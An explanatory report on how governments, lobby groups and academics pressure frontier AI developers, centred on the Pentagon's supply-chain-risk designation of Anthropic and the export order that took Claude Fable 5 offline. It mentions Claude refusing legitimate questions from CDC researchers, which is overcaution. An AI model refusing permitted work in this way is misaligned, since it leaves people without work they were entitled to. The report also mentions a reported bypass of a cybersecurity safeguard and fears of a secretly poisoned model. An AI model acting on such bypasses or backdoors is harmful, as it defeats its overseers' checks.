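# Outside Influence on Frontier AI: How Governments, Lobby Groups and Academia Shape Model Design and Release

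## Who puts pressure on AI developers, and by what means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies do not decide alone how their models behave or who may use them. External actors (governments, lobby or campaign groups, and academic bodies) also try to influence these decisions.

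Outsiders can put pressure on a developer's decisions about training, safeguards, usage policies and release. During training, the developer chooses what material the model learns from and which behaviour to reward. These choices largely determine how the model answers, including whether it will rank politicians. Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with certain requests, such as breaking into a computer network. A usage policy limits by contract what customers may do with a model, even where the model would comply. The release decision covers when a model becomes available, to whom and in what form. A change in training data is much harder to observe than a postponed launch, and may never come to light. A user who gets a different answer from last month's cannot tell whether anyone asked for the change.

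### The levers

Governments put the most direct pressure on developers through legally binding rules. A developer subject to a statute, a regulation or an export control (a legal restriction on giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals) must comply or go to court. US export controls took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in 2026.

Governments are also large customers, so they can attach conditions to a contract or threaten to end it. The Pentagon went further when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

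An informal request has no legal force but may carry an implied threat or reward. American lawyers call this kind of pressure jawboning. Lakier (2026) recalls in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that critics accused President Kennedy of it in the early 1960s, when he used the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to hold steel companies to a price agreement. The risk-analysis firm RANE reports that in June 2026 OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the federal government had vetted.

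How voluntary a government request is depends a good deal on what the company expects to happen if it refuses. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make AI companies disclose information to the government. President Trump has not invoked that act, and his administration describes the provisions of its June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity as voluntary. Yet Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes developers who had just seen what happened to Fable and felt they needed to keep the government happy.

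Lobby groups influence developers indirectly, through the people who write the law. The free-speech group FIRE, for instance, wants a law that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content moderation. Developers also lobby lawmakers themselves.

Public campaigns and lawsuits target a company's reputation or finances. In 2025, actors and their union publicly objected to the likenesses that OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 could produce.

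Academics put pressure on AI developers through argument and published results. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and should act early to keep that ability. Researchers can also press a developer without recommending anything by publishing a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, because buyers and legislators will cite the score.

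### Pressure, influence and independent evaluation

Pressure is an outside attempt to change a decision, whether or not it succeeds. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the pressure. An independent evaluation is an assessment in which nobody with a stake in the outcome controls the method, the result or the publication.

People confuse the first two because they can usually see only the pressure. They can read an official's letter to a company, but they can't observe the meeting where the company decides how to respond. Participants' accounts don't help much. Campaign groups have a strong incentive to say they changed a company's decision, and officials who fear a lawsuit have a strong incentive to deny that they did. A company may present a concession as its own idea, or blame outsiders for an unpopular step it wanted to take anyway.

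The bodies that evaluate AI models are often the same ones that put pressure on developers. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the same executive branch that imposes export controls, and a scholar may measure a model and sign an open letter about it a month later. This overlap doesn't make a test result wrong, but readers need to know who could have altered the result or held it back. Whether the result embarrassed the developer is a separate question, because a fully independent evaluation may put a company under heavy pressure, while one the company controls may put it under none.

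### Persuasion and coercion in US law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government interference with speech, and since 1963 the Supreme Court has applied it to informal pressure as well as formal rules. The leading modern case is *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024).

Maria Vullo headed the New York department that regulates insurers. In 2017 a gun-control group tipped off prosecutors about Carry Guard, an insurance product the National Rifle Association (NRA) promoted to its members. The prosecutors passed the tip to Vullo's department, which found that the policy broke state law, among other things by covering intentional crimes. Up to this point, the department's actions were ordinary regulation. In February 2018, thirteen days after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According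 to the NRA's complaint, Vullo told them the department would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its NRA business and later ended it. Vullo also wrote to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA.

All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may forcefully criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not use state power to suppress its views by pressuring its business partners. The test is whether the conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" aimed at speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Judges consider the official's tone and authority, any mention of consequences, and the recipient's reaction, and no single factor is decisive.

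Lakier reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that officials may not use threats to suppress speech, even if the threat is small or the attempt fails. By the same reasoning, officials could not use threats to make a company promote speech, which matters for any demand that a chatbot give an answer they favour. Some lower courts had previously required pressure strong enough to overwhelm the company's will. Lakier concedes that judges may not share her view that *Vullo* breaks with that approach.

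Despite its victory, the NRA did not get damages. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The court found that earlier law was not clear about regulatory action aimed at the "nonexpressive conduct" of third parties, in this case selling insurance. The Supreme Court refused the NRA's second petition in February 2026, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026). An official who targets an AI developer's contracts could try the same defence.

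The Supreme Court decided the second case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024, four weeks after the first. Two states and five social-media users sued federal officials who had pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms over posts about COVID-19 and elections. In one of the sharper messages, a White House official unhappy with Facebook wrote that colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it". The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of these officials' actions. The majority did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Alito (2024) dissented with two colleagues, citing the trial court's description of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

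Murthy v. Missouri ended in March 2026, when the plaintiffs settled with a new administration that did not want to defend its predecessor. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) shows that the settlement is narrow. It binds three federal health and cybersecurity bodies, covers five platforms, protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and states that it is not an admission. Missouri's attorney general nonetheless announced that it acknowledged Biden-era censorship of three subjects. The announcement treated pressure as proven influence, but the text only repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, and two of the three episodes happened before Biden took office.

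A company that officials threaten can sue without proving that the threat changed anything, but it seldom does, because the same officials may be able to hold up its merger or open an investigation. Lakier points out that the NRA sued in *Vullo* and none of the insurers did. People whose speech is removed have more reason to sue but much less evidence. They may never learn that an official was involved, and after *Murthy* they must trace a specific restriction to specific pressure. Federal law also gives them no damages against federal officials, as a witness told the Senate Commerce Committee, so a court may have no remedy to offer once a threat has worked. The connection is easier to prove when an official publicly takes credit for the pressure. A Techdirt article reposted in 40 Years In The Desert's *Headline of the Day* (2026) reports a ruling against Attorney General Bondi, who had demanded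 that platforms remove speech and then talked about it on Fox News.

It is unsettled how far any of this protects AI developers. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Lakier applied the rule to a letter from Missouri's attorney general, arguing that the power to enforce consumer-protection law does not include the power to threaten companies over how their chatbots rank the president. This is an easy case because the letter targets what a model says. *Vullo* offers much less guidance on a demand to hold back a model because it is good at hacking, since that demand concerns a capability.

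Lakier accepts that some pressure serves democracy by making powerful companies answer to public concerns. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press argues that officials should sometimes be encouraged to contact platforms, for example with facts about foreign interference. If Barnett is right about the dangers of advanced AI, a government that never pressed developers would be failing at its job. The legitimacy of pressure doesn't depend on whether it works. A company may ignore a crude threat, while a sound argument may quite properly persuade a developer to delay a release. The same regulator can also be involved in both kinds of pressure. Within a few months, Vullo's department pursued insurers over an insurance policy that really was illegal, and Vullo allegedly offered to overlook other violations by the same insurers in return for a political favour.

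### Judging whether pressure changed a decision

*Murthy* is useful well beyond the law of standing, because the majority had to work through a large record and ask, post by post, whether officials had caused the platforms' actions. It looked for evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform on a particular topic before that platform acted on that topic. The same approach suits AI cases, with a safeguard or a release date in place of a post. The evidence that can help show whether pressure caused a developer's decision is, from strongest to weakest, documents from the time, earlier plans, the behaviour of comparable developers, the developer's stated reason, and timing.

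Internal documents rank first as evidence because their writers were usually trying to run a company rather than persuade the public. Minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded the view that the New York investigation had turned the gun issue into "a regulatory, legal[,] and compliance matter". That is close to direct evidence of why Lloyd's acted. A document showing only that officials made a request is weaker evidence, and the request has to match what the company then did. In 2021 a White House official suggested that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. Three months later Facebook deleted one such group, which was a different step, and the Supreme Court gave the link between the two events little weight.

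A company's earlier plans are the best evidence against outside influence. Facebook had announced an expansion of its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. When the suggestion about recommendations arrived, Facebook replied that it had already removed all health groups from that feature. Pressure can still make a company act sooner or go further than it had planned, but anyone claiming influence then has to show that it did.

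One way to judge whether pressure changed a company's behaviour is to compare it with similar companies that faced none. LinkedIn restricted posts by Martin Kulldorff, one of the plaintiffs, although the record contained no sign that White House officials had ever communicated with the company. This method is less reliable for frontier developers because there are only a few of them and they watch each other closely. An order against one company may change its competitors' plans even if nobody contacts them. Similar behaviour across the industry could therefore mean either that the pressure had no effect or that it affected every company.

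A developer's stated reason for a decision deserves some weight when it is awkward for the developer to admit, and less when it is convenient. Private statements tend to be better evidence than public ones. For example, the NRA alleged in its complaint that the chairman of the insurance broker Lockton called to say the firm was cutting ties to avoid "losing [its] license" in New York, though this is only the NRA's account of the call. OpenAI and the White House gave different impressions of the government's role in GPT-5.6. OpenAI acknowledged government pressure, while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the company's decision to release a model.

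Timing is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, though most news stories rely on it. It can rule influence out, because a change that came before the pressure cannot be its result, but it rarely proves influence on its own. Lockton's chairman made that call eleven days after the Parkland shooting, when the New York investigation was already under way and a growing public backlash had led other companies to drop the NRA. The timing is consistent with either the investigation or the backlash as the cause.

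The evidence falls into three grades. It is strong where a document from the time gives pressure as the reason for a change and no earlier plan explains it. It is moderate where there is no such document but the developer's own account, the timing and the conduct of comparable companies suggest pressure. It is weak where the claim rests on timing alone, or on the word of someone who gains from it. Pressure may still have occurred where the evidence is weak. The *Murthy* majority itself accepted that officials had played a role in at least some of the platforms' choices, and pressure applied by telephone may leave no document.

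## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift its limits on military use

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From autumn 2025 it pressed Anthropic to remove its remaining limits on military use of the model. Anthropic kept two of them, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have reviewed the Pentagon's actions and reached opposite results. The lawsuits put emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record, so this case is easier to judge than most disputes between a government and an AI developer.

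### From negotiation to ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the policy for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

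In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

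On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The dispute became public that month, as Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons and newspapers reported on the talks. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to lift its restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

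Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even outside defence. Civilian agencies started cutting off access that evening. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

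### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could endanger the systems that use them. Two statutes provide for such designations. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after concluding in 2010 that global supply chains had exposed military networks to attack through counterfeit parts and malicious code. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which gives the Pentagon its powers in 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

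| | § 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National-security systems | A wider range of information technology |
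| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Using both laws gave the Pentagon a second legal basis if one failed. It also split the litigation, because a supplier must challenge a FASCSA exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models.

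Most of the damage Anthropic described came from other companies' reactions to the government's measures. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

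Contractors cannot easily tell how far the ban extends. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the standard FASCSA contract clause prohibits using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that includes accounting or personnel software with Claude built in, and some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. The law firm Steptoe noted in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

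The dispute shows how purchasing power can give a government much more influence over a supplier than the value of a contract suggests. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. The Pentagon could also make its contractors stop using Claude in their work for the department, and Hegseth tried to make them cut all ties with Anthropic. Unlike an export control, such as the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, this influence reaches only companies that want to sell to the government.

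### Judge Lin: the designation was retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she granted summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair process, and misapplied § 3252.

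Lin's main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and grew further when it asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He then complained that the company had used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that Anthropic's speech had motivated the Pentagon.

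Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic said in sworn statements, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users ask it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government then changed its argument and said it feared that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many IT suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon decides which new models to install.

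She also compared what officials said about Anthropic with how they treated it. Three days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth talked of declaring it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it, which is hard to explain if the government suspected the company of sabotage.

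The Pentagon had also skipped some of its own safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth certified that no less intrusive measure was available, yet Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the record. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

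### The D.C. Circuit: a refusal of terms was enough

The D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA exclusion. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

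On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and might do so in ways that deny the military a function it needs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which Katsas accepts that the company's intentions are noble but says the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling did not depend on a remote off switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever.

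The majority relied on two episodes to show that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. In one, Claude had refused questions from researchers at a government agency. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It adds that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The other episode began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object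 to that use.

Neither episode is strong evidence that Claude would fail in combat. The D.C. Circuit asked the easier question of whether a defence secretary could reasonably worry that it would, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also deferred to Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over the alternative of a slow review of every use of Claude by every contractor.

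The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no warning. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and upheld its decision on 3 June, so the court thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. On the harm to Anthropic's reputation, the judges noted that investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion after the exclusion. Lin had given little weight to such growth because it came after her injunction. But the FASCSA exclusion stayed in force throughout, which suggests that the broader boycott was the greater threat to the business.

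### Why the courts disagreed about the motive

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, since that law requires an adversary and FASCSA does not. The courts do conflict over free speech, though both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI and relied on much the same sequence of events.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on this point. Katsas concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the contract term, not because of its speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January and acted only after he refused the term. Katsas gave Hegseth's insults little weight because even the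 angriest post was about access to the model.

Lin instead saw the continued negotiations as officials quietly working towards a deal while their superiors prepared a public punishment, which they announced the day after Amodei's statement. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without recording any security concern.

The courts differed partly because they applied different legal tests. In Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The courts were also judging different measures. Lin had to explain a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached far outside defence, and a disagreement over one clause doesn't explain either very well.

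Michael's memo names both the contract terms and the press coverage. It is strong evidence that Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to act. The publicity seems to have mattered more to how harshly and openly the government acted. In California, the government needed to prove that a company that refused the same clause silently would have received the same designation, but nobody can say with confidence whether that is true.

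### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only deliberate subversion or deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not address the free-speech question.

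Some lawyers for government contractors share her concern. The National Law Review notes that many online services can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and many developers can change their software remotely. Either ability might count as a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading. That would give the Pentagon a powerful threat in almost any software negotiation, though it would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work.

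On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicate which threats the law was meant to address. A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to let the ruling stand, citing Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not ruled on it by late November.

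Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but civilian agencies can still use the model, according to the Associated Press (*Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, myMotherLode).

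### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about dependability and authority. An officer needs to know during an operation that a lawful order to a machine will work. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem for a military, even if Anthropic would usually say yes. The argument about authority is democratic: voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law of war, but neither can replace a private company's management. The Pentagon also denied wanting the prohibited uses. In a February statement reported by WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

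Anthropic can answer that a supplier knows its own product's defects. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from how Claude behaves in testing and were not an attempt to second-guess military decisions. A manufacturer that says a part will fail under a certain load is giving useful information, and a buyer who disagrees can go elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could simply not buy the model. Many outsiders agreed that the government had gone too far, and those who filed briefs for Anthropic included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil-liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

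Even if the Pentagon doesn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibits, the two sides disagree over who decides in doubtful cases. Parnell's assurance about surveillance relies on existing law, which Amodei says leaves gaps. A large-scale analysis of Americans' data could be legal and still be what Anthropic means by mass surveillance. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's lawyers would decide whether such an analysis was allowed, whereas Anthropic's terms would give the company a say.

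The majority's argument is weakest where it connects these two limits to Claude's training. Lin's order describes the usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. If the Pentagon breached the policy, Anthropic could complain or sue, but the software would keep running. Refusals that come from training, by contrast, can interrupt lawful work, as the disease researchers found. The Pentagon had good reason to ask for fewer of these refusals, but deleting two clauses from a contract would not have removed them.

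The Pentagon therefore has a strong case for choosing another supplier, a much weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk, and the weakest for telling unrelated companies to stop dealing with it.

### What changed, and what other developers accepted

The Pentagon applied about as much pressure as a customer can, but Anthropic kept the two limits that started the dispute and accepted the loss of the Pentagon's business.

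Earlier in the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. Neither side disputes this, and Anthropic was responding to a specific demand, so there is strong evidence that the Pentagon influenced its negotiating position. It is less clear how much of the concession took effect, because the two sides had not agreed on a new contract by the time Anthropic sued. The court record doesn't show that Anthropic retrained Claude to satisfy the Pentagon. The clearest change in how a government customer could use the model was made as ordinary customer service, after the disease researchers complained.

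There is much less evidence about other developers. Hegseth's January memo applied to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI would all have faced the same clause in any new agreement. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was trying to get Anthropic to give in and named no contract terms.

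OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order describes the deal's terms only through a leaked internal message, in which Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won business his company had lost, so the message is poor evidence of how well the safeguard works, but it does suggest that the deal included some kind of protection. The order does not reproduce the contract, and it gives no terms for Google or xAI.

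The memo alone is not enough evidence that these companies gave up their limits under pressure. A contract can permit any lawful use and still leave the developer's trained refusals or technical filters in place. A company that never had Anthropic's two prohibitions would have had nothing to give up. Showing influence would require comparing each company's military terms before and after January 2026.

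## The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter, after Anthropic made several promises about how it would work with the government on future models.

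### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company said at the time that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters against misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

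On Thursday 11 June the White House learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Senior officials met the next morning and pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, describes three calls between Amodei and senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The calls settled nothing, and a letter from Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

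The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

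That explanation is Anthropic's own, but it is plausible. An email address and a payment card don't reveal someone's citizenship. Even a passport check would not be enough, because the rules treat permanent US residents like citizens. Business users are even harder to check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the control also covered requests sent by other companies' internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic may see that a customer's software sent such a request but not which employee was behind it.

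The Commerce Department got around this problem when it began to relax the order. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed barred until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access the next day, but was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing members, in the US and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

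### How an export control reaches a hosted model

A customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends a question to a server running the model and gets back an answer, without receiving a copy of the model. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays where it is.

The order combined two legal tools. One is the "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The other tool is the "deemed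 export". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. This is how the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) noted that applying the same rule to every developer might make it illegal to build frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them.

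Both tools depend on the idea that using a model amounts to receiving its technology, but the department's past practice suggests otherwise. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS decided that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS doesn't already have it.

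The department could answer that users can copy a model through its replies. In distillation, a developer collects a huge number of answers from a strong model and trains its own model on them, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this makes access an export. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from the finished program that runs on a computer, though it takes much effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude such programs from the deemed-export rule. The essay accepts that employees who handle the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, probably receive controlled technology. The order therefore had a firmer legal basis against some of Anthropic's engineers than against its customers.

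The letter's restrictions were also broader than its stated grounds. It relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it covered Canadians and Germans too. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

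No court ruled on the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned.

### Amazon's position

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing. According to *Investor and Informant*, in the newsletter aicentral, Amazon sells competing models through the same cloud business, and the order did not affect any of them.

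Accounts differ on how the report reached the White House. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to take it to Bessent. Politico's source says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

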